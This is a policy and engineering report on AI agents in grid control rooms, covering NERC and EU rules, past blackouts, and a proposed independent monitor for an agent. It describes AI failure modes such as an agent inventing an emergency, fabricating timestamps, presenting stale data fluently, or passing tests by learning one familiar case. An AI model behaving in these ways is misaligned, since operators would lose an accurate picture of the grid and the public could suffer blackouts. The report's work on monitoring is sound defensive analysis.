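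A certified operator must still be at the desk throughout, but the standards don't specify what control that operator must have over the agent. They don't require a stop control, a limit on how many actions the agent can take in a row, or a warning before it acts.

### Access to the control system

An agent also needs an electronic connection to the systems that monitor and control the grid, so the Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards apply. CIP-004 covers people with access to the more important of these systems. Before granting access, a company must confirm the person's identity, check seven years of criminal history and provide security training. If the person is dismissed, the company must remove their access within 24 hours.

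An AI agent can't pass the criminal record check that CIP-004 requires for people with access to protected systems. SCADA can send commands without one because the standards treat it as part of the protected system, not as a person using it. A company could classify an agent the same way. The agent would then come under the technical rules, including CIP-010's controls on software changes, and CIP-004 would apply to the staff who can log in to it or alter it. This seems a better fit than giving the agent an employee's account. It doesn't settle how much the agent may do once connected, since CIP-004 was designed to keep untrustworthy people out and offers little protection against a trusted program that makes a bad decision.

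If a vendor hosts the agent outside the company's premises, the connection needs protection as well. Texas RE's *Spring Standards, Security, & Reliability Workshop* (2026), slides from the regional body for Texas, lists the relevant duties under CIP-005. Companies need ways to detect and disable vendors' active remote sessions, including system-to-system sessions that involve no person. A grid company could use the same means to cut off a misbehaving agent.

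The slides also give the definition of a control center as a facility "hosting operating personnel" who monitor and control the grid. Whether a site meets this definition helps determine how strict its security duties are. A site where an agent did this work with no staff present might not qualify, though the absence of staff would be a poor reason for weaker protection. FERC approved a revised definition in a separate order in March 2026.

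Order No. 919 makes it easier to run control systems on virtual machines, which share hardware with other virtual machines. The new version of CIP-004 it approved becomes mandatory in July 2028, though companies may adopt it earlier. Neither the order's summary of the changes nor its list of new and revised terms mentions AI agents.

Under several requirements, a company can claim an exception if its system cannot perform the required action, provided the company finds an equally effective alternative. NERC's example was a "black box" device with few settings. FERC objected that companies could grant themselves this exception without telling anyone, and ordered NERC to set criteria and make reporting mandatory. Companies that buy AI systems they cannot inspect may be tempted to rely on the same exception.

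### Alrich's case against agents in control

Some people in the industry want to change the standards to accommodate agents. In Energy Central's *Why not let AI operate the power grid?*, Tom Alrich, a long-standing blogger on the CIP standards, describes a February 2026 discussion among well-known grid security specialists. By his account, they had already assumed that the standards should admit AI and were discussing how. Alrich thinks an agent should never control a system that operates or monitors the grid.

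Alrich argues that people accept a risky technology only if they can reliably assess the risk before using it and are confident that the supplier will fix any serious problem or at least warn them about it. For example, very few organisations give up email, because they can examine their defences against phishing and strengthen them if necessary. When a serious software flaw such as log4shell comes to light, users assume that developers will fix it or tell them that they can't.

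On this account, a large language model cannot be adequately assessed beforehand because its learned connections are too complex for anyone to read. Alrich says the grid needs 100% certainty, but nobody could inspect the model and establish that it would never invent an emergency and disconnect a line. Alrich contrasts this with an older expert system, whose if-then rules came from interviews with specialists.

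A supplier can add a control that blocks one harmful output, but the same complexity prevents it from tracing and removing the cause, so the problem may return in a slightly different form. Alrich therefore concludes that nobody should rewrite CIP-004 to treat agents like people who have passed a background check, but accepts that agents may advise an authorised person.

The demand for certainty is the weakest step in the argument. Grid companies plan for the loss of any single element because they cannot be certain that equipment will work. Relays sometimes trip healthy lines, and operators make mistakes. Nobody can judge operators' reliability by examining their brains, so NERC relies on exams, training and supervision. If the standard is an acceptably low error rate, testing can provide evidence about whether an agent meets it, even though nobody understands the agent's inner workings.

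That evidence requires many trials, which strengthens Alrich's argument. If an agent makes a dangerous error in a fraction *p* of cases, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Setting this to 5% gives *n* ≈ 3/*p*. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one case in 10,000 goes wrong, a company needs about 30,000 trials without a dangerous error, under conditions like those the agent will meet. Xiong'an's 20 abnormal events, even if none involved a dangerous error, would rule out only error rates above about 14%. An agent's mistakes may also be less independent than people's, because twenty companies using the same model could all make the same mistake in the same heatwave.

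A better reply to Alrich is to accept that the model cannot be audited and put the safeguard outside it. Suppose the agent can only request that a line be opened, and a conventional program blocks any request that would violate N-1 security. Engineers can inspect that program, test it and repair it permanently. If the agent invented an emergency, it still could not disconnect a line the grid needed. Alrich's premises are about the model, but the conclusion covers the whole system, which an auditable check can make safer than the model alone.

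However, the check uses the same grid data as everything else, so a wrongly recorded switch could make its result wrong. It also cannot help when an agent fails to act, because there is no request to refuse. Alrich's argument is therefore strong against giving an agent unrestricted access, but much weaker against letting it take a narrow set of actions that something else has checked.

Alrich's exemption for AI models that only advise deserves more doubt. It relies on the CIP standards' 15-minute test, which requires protection for equipment whose loss or misuse could harm the grid within 15 minutes. Alrich reasons that a model which only advises can't affect the grid that quickly. But an operator with an overload to clear may act on bad advice within two minutes, and one who depends on an agent to sort alarms may not be able to tell which ones matter when it fails. Whether a tool meets the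 test should depend on how operators use it as well as whether it can send commands. Alrich dismisses blind obedience as a problem of naive staff, but automation bias also affects experienced professionals.

### Europe's rules for control-room staff

The European Union regulates control-room staff through the System Operation Guideline, which is a binding regulation despite its name and has been in force since 2017. It requires each transmission company to train and certify the employees who run its grid in real time. An employee without the certificate may not work unsupervised in the control room. Training takes place on the job and in a simulated control room, and must prepare staff for emergencies as well as normal operation.

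The main difference from North America is that each European company certifies its own staff, with no common exam like NERC's. A company that introduced an agent could add the agent's typical mistakes to its certification programme without waiting for an outside body, but no outside exam would reveal the omission if it didn't.

The Guideline also makes the company responsible for handling breaches of its security limits and requires contingency analysis at least every 15 minutes, twice as often as NERC's minimum. Software may do the calculation, as in North America. The certification rules refer to a person and an employee, so an agent cannot be the certified employee, but no provision covers an agent that acts while a certified employee watches.

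### The EU AI Act

The AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates the AI system itself. Its strictest general duties apply to "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists high-risk uses, including AI intended as a safety component in the supply of electricity. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) concludes that most agents count as AI systems under the Act but are not necessarily high-risk. Whether a grid agent is high-risk depends on what "safety component" means.

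The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) rewrote that definition in July. A component now qualifies if it is intended to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property, or if its failure would endanger them. AI used solely for non-safety aspects of user assistance, performance optimisation or automation does not qualify, unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

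A vendor might describe the line-opening agent as a tool for reducing congestion costs, which sounds like performance optimisation. That description matters because the provider determines the intended purpose. But if the agent acts autonomously and a malfunction could black out a city, its failure endangers people however the vendor describes it. The provider has a stronger case for calling it optimisation in advice mode, where an error does no harm until an operator acts on it. The Act also exempts some Annex III systems that perform only a narrow or preparatory task and pose no significant risk.

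A recital in the original Act describes safety components of critical infrastructure as systems that protect the infrastructure or people but are not necessary for the infrastructure to function, such as water-pressure monitoring. An agent that had become essential to running the grid might fall outside that description. But it would be odd to exempt an agent from the rules because the grid depends on it, and recitals only guide interpretation, so a court could well prefer the new wording about dangerous failures.

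If the agent is high-risk, Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires its provider to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Those people must be able to understand its abilities and limits, watch for malfunctions, interpret its output correctly and remain aware of automation bias. They must also be able to disregard or reverse its output, and to stop it in a safe state. Under Article 26, the company using the agent must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

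These duties fill much of the gap in NERC's standards, which specify who staffs the control desk but not what that person can do about an agent. Article 14 does not require a person to approve every action, so autonomous mode remains possible, but oversight must match the risk and the system's degree of autonomy.

The stop requirement is complicated to apply to a grid because an agent may be halted partway through a sequence. Suppose the operator halts it after the power station has lowered its output but before the line has opened. The overload remains, and the area is 40 megawatts short. The designers have to decide in advance whether a safe state means finishing the sequence or undoing it. Stopping the agent also will not end a cascade that has already begun.

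Gardhouse and colleagues consider the Act's approach to oversight ill-suited to systems meant to work largely without people. They also argue that agents worsen the information gaps between the companies that make the underlying model, build the agent and use it. A grid company using an agent may have to train operators in the model's limits even though the model's maker has never explained them. RTE builds its own agent interface, so it would know more about its system than a company buying a finished product, but it would still depend on the model's supplier.

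None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to take effect in August 2026, but the European Union postponed them because technical standards and national arrangements for assessing compliance were late. They will now apply to the uses listed in Annex III from 2 December 2027. SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a legal news report, lists critical infrastructure among the areas with that deadline. For AI in regulated products such as lifts, the date is August 2028.

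Systems already in service by December 2027 are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards. TenneT's GridOptions would benefit from this exemption even if it counted as high-risk. Providers and users of high-risk systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if the systems were in service earlier, so state-owned grid companies will have to work out whether they count as public authorities. Companies often replace the language model underlying an agent. If a new model counts as a significant change in design, most agents built on language models will soon lose the exemption, but if it doesn't, an agent could keep the exemption while behaving quite differently from the one that went into service.

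### Guidance in 2025 and 2026

NERC and FERC do not appear to have published anything in 2025 or 2026 that settles whether an agent may issue a switching command. NERC's November 2024 white paper remains its most direct treatment of AI in real-time operations. Texas RE's April 2026 workshop included a session on AI, but it was about security assessment.

Britain is outside the EU and has no equivalent of the AI Act. Its energy regulator, Ofgem, published guidance on the ethical use of AI in the energy sector in May 2025. The guidance recommends clear accountability, competent staff and controls proportionate to the risk. It adds no obligations to those companies already have, so a British company has to decide for itself which controls on a switching agent would be proportionate.

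In December 2025, cybersecurity agencies including CISA in the United States and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre published more specific advice. Their joint principles cover AI in operational technology, the systems that control physical equipment. The agencies want people to remain responsible for safety decisions and warn against leaving those decisions to language models. They also recommend fail-safes in case the AI goes wrong. The principles are voluntary, but they address the case that NERC's binding standards leave open, where a certified operator is at the desk but the software makes the decisions.

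## How operators lose an accurate picture of the grid

The system operators on duty at FirstEnergy, an Ohio grid company, on the afternoon of 14 August 2003 all held NERC certificates. They had the authority to cut off customers if nothing else would keep the grid secure, and NERC's policies required them to do so. They cut off no one because they did not realise their own grid was in danger until about twenty minutes before the blackout. The software that should have alerted them had stopped working, and their screens did not show that it had failed. A person overseeing an AI agent usually depends on the same measurements and programs as the agent, so both can be wrong in the same way at the same time.

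### Ohio, 14 August 2003

FirstEnergy ran the lines around Cleveland and Akron, and the Midwest ISO (MISO) was its reliability coordinator. MISO lost an accurate picture of the grid before FirstEnergy did. According to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force, MISO's state estimator produced a result with an unacceptable error at about 12:15, because the program's model still included a line that was out of service. An analyst turned off the trigger that ran the program every five minutes, corrected the line's status and had a good solution by 13:00, but forgot to turn the trigger back on before going to lunch.

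Staff noticed the problem at about 14:40. By then another line, Stuart–Atlanta in southern Ohio, had touched a tree and tripped. The line was outside MISO's territory and its status was not linked to MISO's model, so the state estimator could not match the measured flows to a network that still included it. At 15:09 a MISO operator told the engineer working on the problem that the line was in service. Twenty minutes later the operator telephoned PJM, the coordinator responsible for the line, and learned that it was out. The tools returned to full automatic operation at 16:04, two minutes before the cascade. Losing Stuart–Atlanta had no significant effect on the flows in FirstEnergy's area and contributed to the blackout only by keeping MISO's software from working.

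FirstEnergy's alarms stopped shortly after 14:14. The alarm program stalled while processing one event, and new data piled up behind it until they overflowed. The rest of the energy management system could still send commands and mostly kept collecting correct measurements. It also supplied correct data to MISO and to American Electric Power (AEP), a neighbouring grid company. Only the part that alerts operators to changes had failed, and it could not alert them to its own failure.

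At 14:41 the server that hosted the alarm program failed too. The system moved everything to a backup, including the stalled program, and the backup failed 13 minutes later. Screens that normally refreshed every one to three seconds now took up to 59 seconds. The paper on the strip charts kept scrolling, but the pens stayed at the last valid value and drew flat lines. The Task Force found no indication that any operator noticed or reported this. Each server failure automatically paged the computer staff, who restarted the main server at 15:08. Its diagnostics showed every expected process running, so they concluded that the repair had worked. Alarms still weren't reaching the control room, but the computer staff didn't ask the operators about them.

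Three minutes before that restart, at 15:05, Harding–Chamberlin became the first of FirstEnergy's big lines to fail. It touched a tree and disconnected while carrying only 44% of its rating. According to the investigators' simulations, the grid had been N-1 secure until then. Now losing a second line, Hanna–Juniper, would push a third past its emergency limit, and FirstEnergy had 30 minutes to correct this. Hanna–Juniper hit a tree after 26 minutes. Star–South Canton, which had already tripped and reconnected more than once, tripped again at 15:41 and did not reconnect. The investigators found no evidence in the logs or telephone recordings that anyone at FirstEnergy knew Harding–Chamberlin had failed until after the blackout.

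People outside FirstEnergy repeatedly called its operators about problems on the grid. At 14:32 AEP asked about the first brief trip of Star–South Canton, a line the two companies shared, but FirstEnergy had seen no sign of it. AEP called again at 15:19 to say that its own relay had confirmed the trip, and the FirstEnergy operator replied that there was no problem because there had been no alarms. A minute later AEP decided to treat some of its own evidence as a "fluke". From 15:35 power stations reported voltage spikes, and FirstEnergy's operators began to suspect a fault on another company's system. MISO called at 15:36 to warn what would happen if the Hanna–Juniper line failed, but it had already been out for four minutes. A tree-trimming crew also reported seeing a line hit a tree, but they named the wrong line, and the operator could see power still flowing on the one they named.

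At 15:42, 88 minutes after the last alarm, an operator told the computer staff, "Nothing seems to be updating on the computers." A few minutes later the shift supervisor told a manager that they seemed to be losing the system. By then only cutting off at least 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron might have prevented the blackout, and the Task Force thinks even that may have been too late. Nobody tried it before the Sammis–Star line tripped at 16:05:57 and the cascade began.

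The failure at FirstEnergy developed much more slowly than the Iberian blackout of April 2025, and the clues were available to its operators. But they worked in rooms on opposite sides of a hall, kept separate handwritten logs and had no wall map of the network. One desk's log records the loss of alarms at 14:14, though the operator may have written the entry later. The other desk's log first mentions the loss at 15:45.

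### Arizona and Southern California, 8 September 2011

In 2011, a series of failures lasting 11 minutes left about 2.7 million customers without power in Arizona, Southern California and the Mexican state of Baja California. According to a joint investigation by FERC and NERC staff (2012), it began when a technician at an Arizona substation skipped a step in a switching list. At 15:27:39 the 500-kilovolt Hassayampa–North Gila line tripped. Any grid should survive the loss of one line, but much of the power moved onto the lower-voltage network of the Imperial Irrigation District (IID), in the desert of southeastern California. Within 40 seconds two IID transformers at Coachella Valley overloaded and disconnected, and the failures spread from there.

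IID's software had detected the weak point 44 minutes earlier. Its contingency analysis showed that if one of the two transformers failed, the other would carry about 139% of its normal rating, above the 127% at which its relay would disconnect it. The program gave no sound or pop-up message. It only marked the result in colour on a page that the operator had to call up and did not have open.

A louder warning might not have helped, because FERC and NERC found no indication that IID would have acted on the result if the operator had seen it. Similar results had appeared on other days that summer, and each time the company had relied on starting extra generation after a first transformer failure. Even its fastest turbines took about ten minutes to reach full output, and on 8 September there was less than one minute before the relays acted.

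The analysis had also warned about the loss of a transformer inside IID's network, but the event that happened was the loss of the Hassayampa–North Gila line. IID's model represented the grid beyond its borders with imaginary generators at the ends of the connecting lines, and its studies showed that losing Hassayampa–North Gila would not affect the transformers. In real time, IID's operators could see only one or two connection points beyond their own system, so they saw flows change suddenly but couldn't see why. Three seconds after the line tripped, the load on the transformers exceeded the meters' range, and the readings were no longer accurate.

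Other control rooms also had an incomplete picture. California ISO could not see the transformers trip. The operator at WECC, the western reliability coordinator, could see this and noticed it among many other alarms, but was concentrating on when the 500-kilovolt line would return. Arizona Public Service (APS), which operated the line, had wrongly told WECC that it would be back within minutes. The voltages at the two ends of the line had moved too far out of step to reconnect it safely, and APS operators had no display that showed them this at the time. APS owned a state estimator and a contingency analysis program, but neither was in operation, and it relied on a manual of cases studied in advance.

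The state estimator at the Western Area Power Administration's Lower Colorado office (WALC), a federal grid operator, had stopped solving more than half an hour before the disturbance, and WALC told nobody. WECC's own analysis showed that several possible failures would break limits in WALC's area, but WECC did not know that WALC had lost its tools and so had no reason to pass the results on.

### What an AI agent would have reported

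Suppose FirstEnergy had had an agent in advice mode, and at 15:20 an operator asked it whether AEP was right about Star–South Canton. An agent that worked from the alarm log would find nothing after 14:14 and reply that there was no record of a trip. It might add that all the 345-kilovolt lines were in service, although Harding–Chamberlin had been out for 15 minutes. The screen, the log and the agent would then all seem to contradict the telephone call. But the agent's agreement with the log would add no evidence, because it would give the same answer whenever the log was empty, whether the grid was healthy or the alarm program had failed.

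In a silent failure like this one, an agent's data source matters more than how well it reasons. An agent that took breaker positions straight from SCADA would have done better, because SCADA was still working. It would have found Harding–Chamberlin open. Star–South Canton had reconnected itself, so the agent would have found that line closed and needed a history of breaker movements to confirm what AEP had seen.

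An operator can notice such a failure because alarms stop arriving. More than an hour without one is odd on a hot afternoon with voltages sagging. The agent's answer should always include the time of the last alarm, because "No trips recorded, last alarm received at 14:14" would prompt a question that "no trips recorded" would not. Calls from outside are even better evidence, because they rely on other people's equipment. FirstEnergy's operators used their own screens to judge whether AEP was right, although AEP's call was a reason to test the screens. They compared a report with the actual breaker positions only after AEP told them that a line had tripped and stayed out.

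Stale data are harder to spot because the tool still gives an answer. If a MISO operator had asked an agent at 15:15 what the loss of the Hanna–Juniper line would do, and the agent had used the last good contingency analysis, it would probably have reported no overload. That analysis dated from 13:07, before FirstEnergy lost a 597-megawatt generating unit at 13:31 and the Harding–Chamberlin line at 15:05. In fact, losing Hanna–Juniper would have pushed another line over its emergency limit. MISO's separate program for monitoring key groups of lines did make this error, because its model still had Harding–Chamberlin in service.

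If the agent displayed the time of the measurement, operators could see that its answer relied on an old one. A reading that has stopped changing is another sign of bad data, and so is one stuck at the top of a meter's range, as IID's may have been. Missing data are harder to notice. When no link carries a line's status into the model, the model continues to treat the line as in service, and the agent has no old timestamp to display.

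An agent could have helped IID most by flagging the contingency result that nobody was looking at. Software can read every contingency result as it arrives, compare it with both the relay's trip setting and the transformer's emergency rating, and alert the operator to the dangerous one. An agent could also have helped MISO, whose alarms identified FirstEnergy's open breakers but not the lines they belonged to. Operators had to look up which line each breaker belonged to, and they missed the alarms. An endnote in the Task Force report says that FirstEnergy's own contingency analysis was probably running that afternoon but that nobody consulted it.

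But people can also leave an agent's report unread, and if the report omits a result, the operator has less reason than before to open the original page. One remedy is to require a named person to acknowledge each serious result and write down what they will do about it. That would also have exposed IID's habit of waiting. An agent that had learned from IID's past operations would probably have recommended waiting too.

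An agent with data on only part of the grid can describe that part correctly and still miss the cause of a problem. An agent that relied on IID's systems would have described IID's own network correctly at 15:27 but had no data on the Hassayampa–North Gila line. If an operator had asked why flows had jumped, the agent could only have looked for causes within its data, and it might well have offered one. When flows change on the lines to a neighbour without a matching event on the operator's own network, the operator should telephone the neighbour before accepting an explanation. An agent can make this easier by stating where its model of the grid ends.

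FERC and NERC recommended that companies share more live data, which would give both people and agents a wider view of the grid. More sharing would not have been enough by itself in 2011, because WECC already had a wider view than anyone else. Some of WECC's data were also unreliable. Its real-time model gave the Coachella Valley transformers half the impedance that its planning model did.

### What TOP-010 requires

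NERC responded to failures of this kind with two standards, TOP-010 for transmission operators and balancing authorities, and IRO-018 for reliability coordinators. *Reliability Coordinator Real-time Reliability Monitoring and Analysis Capabilities*, the text of IRO-018, sets out the duties that both standards impose. FERC approved IRO-018 in September 2016, 13 years after the blackout in Ohio.

The first duty is to have a procedure for managing the quality of real-time data. It must include criteria for judging that quality, a way of showing it to the system operator, and steps for fixing problems with whoever supplies the data. FERC made NERC raise the requirement's risk rating from medium to high. An early draft of TOP-010, NERC's *Real-time Reliability Monitoring and Analysis Capabilities* (2015), listed some criteria: values outside a set range, measurements that had not changed within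 a set time, and automatic readings that someone had manually replaced. The adopted text of IRO-018 requires criteria but doesn't specify them, so each company decides how old a measurement may be before the display marks it as suspect.

The second duty applies the same three elements to the analysis behind the half-hourly assessment of the grid. It covers, for example, a state estimator that has stopped solving, as happened at MISO and WALC. The third duty directly addresses the alarm failure at FirstEnergy. The company must have an "alarm process monitor" that notifies its system operators when the alarm processor fails. Engineers often call this an independent monitor. The requirement does not use the word "independent", but in practice the monitor has to keep working when the alarm program stalls, or it cannot notify anyone. The notice must also go to the operators, whereas in 2003 the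 automatic pages went to the computer staff, who told nobody in the control room.

These duties would have helped IID less. Its contingency analysis was working and produced the right result, but the page showing that result was closed. Requirements for data quality and analysis quality don't address this. They also don't give a company a wider view of its neighbours.

These requirements also fit AI agents only in part. If an agent carries out or interprets some of the analysis in a real-time assessment, the company arguably needs criteria for the quality of the agent's work and a way to show that quality to the operator. The monitoring requirement is narrower because it covers only the alarm processor. Suppose a company puts an agent between the alarm processor and the operator, who now reads the agent's summaries and seldom opens the raw list. If the agent stalls while the alarm processor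 keeps running, a monitor that meets the requirement won't alert the operator.

### A monitor for an AI agent

Such a monitor has to test whether a change on the grid reaches the operator through the agent. Checking that the software is running is not enough. After FirstEnergy's restart at 15:08, every process was running but the alarms still did not work. Similarly, an answer from an agent within two seconds in good English only means that its server is running.

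One test is to have a conventional program outside the agent change the status of a dummy breaker every five minutes. The breaker would exist in SCADA but correspond to no real equipment. The program would then check that the alarm arrives and that the agent's next report mentions the change within 30 seconds. At FirstEnergy, the alarm check would have failed by about 14:20, some 45 minutes before the first big line went out. The dummy breakers should vary in name and location so that the agent cannot pass by handling one familiar case, and the operator's display should label them as tests.

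The monitor also has to check the age of the data behind each answer. If an answer given at time *t* depends on measurements taken at times *t*₁, *t*₂ and so on, its age is

*A* = *t* − min(*t*₁, *t*₂, …),

so the oldest input counts. For the MISO question at 15:15, *A* is at least 128 minutes, because the analysis dated from 13:07. With a limit of ten minutes, the monitor would withhold the answer or mark it as out of date. The times must be those at which the equipment took the measurements. FirstEnergy's strip charts had fresh paper and old values, and a file that arrived a second ago can have the same fault. The monitor should take the times from the record of the agent's tool calls, since a language model can invent a time as easily as any other detail.

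Another test is to ask the agent questions with known answers, such as which 345-kilovolt lines are open, and have a conventional program compare its replies with SCADA data. This would catch an agent that omits a line from its summary or relies on old information from earlier in the conversation. It could also catch an agent that mistakes a study for the live grid, for instance when an operator returns after an hour to a session in which RTE's interface still holds a modified grid.

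This works only if the monitor doesn't share the agent's weaknesses. A second copy of the same language model, given the same data, would probably accept the same outdated reading. The monitor needs its own computer and its own connection to the measurements. It should also send a regular "all well" signal to a device on the operator's desk that sounds an alarm when the signal stops, so that the operator notices if the monitor fails.

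Even a good monitor that detects a total alarm failure like FirstEnergy's at the first test could easily miss a partial one. If each test picks an alarm channel at random, 12 tests in an hour have only about an 11% chance of finding a fault that affects 1% of the channels. Testing more often would also produce more false warnings. Even at this rate, which is 288 tests a day, a false failure rate of 1% would produce almost three false warnings daily, and operators would soon discount them. One FirstEnergy employee told investigators that it was not unusual for alarms to fail.

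The age test can miss outdated switch positions. Power flows fluctuate constantly, so a flow that stays exactly the same for ten minutes is suspicious, but a breaker can properly stay closed for months. An answer can therefore pass the test while combining fresh flows with a line status that nobody has updated. This happened with the Stuart–Atlanta line, and the error was found because the state estimator could not make the measured flows fit the model. An agent that responded to the failed solution by continuing with the previous one would have hidden the best available clue that the line's status was wrong.

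Old data is particularly hard to recognise when it is presented in fluent language. The strip charts looked wrong to anyone who studied them, because a real load never draws a straight line. But an agent can put the same stale figure into a newly worded sentence each time someone asks, which makes the figure seem current. The figure may also come from a shift note or an earlier reply instead of a tool call, in which case the monitor has no timestamp to check. Designers can reduce the danger by having a conventional program insert each number and its timestamp directly from the database, and by marking any statement about the present grid that has no such source.

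When the monitor does sound, the operator needs another way to see the grid. The Task Force says operators who know they have lost their alarms can potentially keep working by scanning individual displays, although this is slow and the right screen is hard to find quickly. FERC and NERC recommend telling the reliability coordinator and neighbouring companies at once when contingency analysis fails, so that someone else can watch the area. A company that loses its agent could do both, provided its operators still practise reading the displays without it.

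## Alarm floods and AI alarm summaries

In 2003, FirstEnergy's operators received no alarms for an hour and a half and took the silence to mean that nothing was wrong. Control rooms far more often have the opposite problem, an alarm flood, in which messages arrive faster than anyone can deal with them. A language model seems well suited to sorting a flood because it can read thousands of short messages in the time an operator needs for a few, but its sorting also determines which messages the operator never reads.

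### What an alarm is for

The American standard ISA-18.2 and the international standard IEC 62682 both define an alarm as a visible and audible signal of a malfunction, a deviation or an abnormal condition that requires a timely response from the operator. Bhatt, Patel and colleagues (2017), in *Improvements in Transmission Control Center Alarm Management Practices*, take "timely" to mean anything from immediately to within 30 minutes. An alarm deliberately interrupts the operator, so it should come only when the operator has something to do. IChemE (2021), the chemical engineers' professional body, lists "pump stopped" and "valve closed" as examples of normal events that should not raise an alarm.

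Grid control rooms seldom follow this. Bhatt and colleagues found three kinds of messages scrolling on the same screens: true alarms, status information that helps operators follow the state of the grid, and technical data for equipment staff that operators don't need.

### One fault, many messages

Girouard (1987) works through a fault on one of two neighbouring transformers in *Un système expert pour la gestion en temps réel des alarmes*, a thesis written with help from staff at the Quebec grid company Hydro-Québec. The first transformer's protection should open three breakers. Two of them open, but the third, which the two transformers share, sticks and leaves the fault connected. Backup protection then disconnects the second transformer as well, opening two more breakers. All this happens within about half a second and leaves the operator with seven new messages, three about protection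 operating and four about breakers opening. None of them names the stuck breaker, so the operator has to identify it by noticing that the message reporting its opening is missing.

A larger disturbance also changes flows and voltages elsewhere, and every limit crossed adds a message. Many systems send another message when each value returns to normal. Girouard puts the total at dozens or even hundreds. Only a few of these messages identify the cause and the protection that dealt with it, and they can be anywhere in the list. Whether a message matters depends on the others. For example, a breaker opening is unremarkable just after a fault on its own line, but worrying if there was no fault.

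### How the industry measures a flood

The usual limits come from ISA-18.2, IEC 62682 and EEMUA 191, a guide from a British association of industrial equipment users. The guide's fourth edition is EEMUA's *Alarm Systems* (2024). The figures below follow the IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021).

| Measure, per operator console | Target | Poor |
|---|---|---|
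| Average rate | about 1 alarm in ten minutes | more than 2 |
| Peak rate | at most 10 in any ten minutes | more than 20 |
| Time in flood | under 1% | over 2.5% |
| Stale alarms | under 5 (ISA and IEC) or 10 (EEMUA) | more than 20 |
| Priority mix | 80% low, 15% medium, 5% high | a marked departure from this |

An alarm flood begins when more than ten alarms arrive in ten minutes and ends when the rate drops below five in ten minutes. An average of one alarm every ten minutes, or about 150 a day, gives the operator time to assess each alarm, act, and see the equipment respond. Bhatt and colleagues give 300 a day as the most an operator can manage. A standing alarm is one whose condition persists, and it is considered stale after about a day. The mix of priorities also matters, because a "high" label doesn't help the operator choose what to read first if half the alarms carry it.

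### Milford Haven

The best-known alarm flood happened at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, on 24 July 1994. An electrical storm disrupted the plant in the morning, and an explosion followed about five hours later. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) found that two operators were supposed to recognise, acknowledge and act on 275 alarms in the 11 minutes before the explosion. That is one alarm every 2.4 seconds, or 25 times the rate at which a flood begins.

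HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* reports that a control valve was shut while the control system showed it open, so liquid was entering a vessel but not leaving it. The operators' graphics gave them no overview of the process, the excessive number of alarms made their response less effective, and they tried to keep running a unit that they should have shut down. Fewer alarms would have helped, but the operators also needed an overview of the plant, which a list of alarms could not give them.

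### Alarm rates in grid control rooms

FirstEnergy counted the alarms at one of its transmission switching desks over 181 days in 2016 and 2017. Bhatt and colleagues report an average of 786 a day, ranging from 170 to 6,467. The desk was in an alarm flood 26.3% of the time, against a target of under 1%. One device sent 34,502 alarms, about 190 a day, more than the recommended load for the entire desk.

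The average doesn't match the stated total of 275,565, which comes to about 1,520 a day. The average probably leaves out return-to-normal messages, since these made up almost half of the total. FirstEnergy concluded that it was asking operators to decide which alarms to ignore.

Local networks can produce even more alarms. OG&E, an electricity company in Oklahoma, logged over a million alarms from voltage regulators in January 2023, 92.9% of its log. *Keeping Up with the Landscape* (Hemmati, Custer and colleagues, 2023) found that these came and went too quickly to appear on the operators' screens. The operators still had to acknowledge thousands of other alarms each day.

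Limits from the process industry don't suit a grid well, and the IChemE Safety Centre advises other industries to recalibrate them. A refinery is in a steady state most of the time, but a grid crosses hundreds of miles of open country, where a storm can trip dozens of lines in an afternoon even when every relay works correctly. The measures also count each message as a separate problem, while an experienced operator may treat seven messages from one substation as a single event.

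In other ways the limits are too lenient. Ten minutes per alarm would not have helped the Californian operators who had less than one minute in 2011. A grid company also can't remove status changes from the alarm list as freely as a chemical plant can, because a breaker that opens without an order can be the first step of a cascade, while a closed valve may be a normal event in a refinery.

### Two seconds each

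Suppose 300 alarms arrive at a steady rate over ten minutes, or one every two seconds. An operator who needs ten seconds to read and judge each alarm clears 60 in those ten minutes. The other 240 take another 40 minutes, provided that no new alarms arrive.

An operator who works through the alarms in order falls four minutes further behind with every minute of the flood. Alarm number 240 arrives eight minutes in, and the operator reaches it 32 minutes later. If it concerned a loss of N-1 security, the 30 minutes allowed for restoring that security would already have run out.

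Operators don't read alarms strictly in order. With the recommended priority mix, only 15 of the 300 alarms would be high priority, and reading those takes two and a half minutes. Reading by priority works when the priorities are right, but engineers assign them in advance. Girouard objects that sorting by fixed priority ignores the context in which an alarm arrives.

### Removing bad alarms

The easiest remedy is to find the few points that send most of the messages. At the FirstEnergy desk, two points accounted for 20% of them. Many such alarms "chatter", switching on and off as a value hovers around its limit. Engineers can stop this by widening the band around the limit or delaying the alarm by a few seconds.

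A more thorough review checks whether an operator would act on each possible message. OG&E began with reclosers, which are breakers on local lines that reconnect automatically after a brief fault. Specialists and then senior operators considered 102 signals from two types of recloser and kept nine as alarms. When Hemmati and colleagues applied the new rules to old logs, they found that alarms from one type would have fallen from 15,924 to 423 in January 2023, and alarms from the other from 184,782 to 1,057 in May. These figures don't show whether operators would have missed anything, and OG&E had yet to try the new screens in its control room.

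OG&E's plan moves the remaining messages to a second display, where an operator can still find them, though probably not during a storm. Delaying alarms is riskier, because an event shorter than the delay never triggers one. The first trip of the Star–South Canton line in 2003, which AEP telephoned about, was so brief that a long delay could have hidden it. The company therefore needs a log that records each change before the filter acts on it and that operators can search quickly.

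### Suppression by state

Some alarms are usually useful but pointless in certain conditions. For example, an alarm that a transformer carries no current adds nothing once the transformer is out of service. Software can hide alarms that are a normal consequence of something the operator already knows, or a whole class of alarms during a thunderstorm. Operators can also "shelve" a nuisance alarm, which hides it for a limited time.

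The hidden alarms are true but expected, and the operator can recover them from a list of everything currently suppressed. Shelved alarms should return automatically when their time runs out. However, suppression depends on accurate data about the state of the equipment. If the grid model wrongly shows a transformer as out of service, suppression hides the alarm for a real loss of current. Suppressing a class of alarms during a thunderstorm also hides those alarms when real faults are most likely, so the display should show how many alarms each rule is suppressing.

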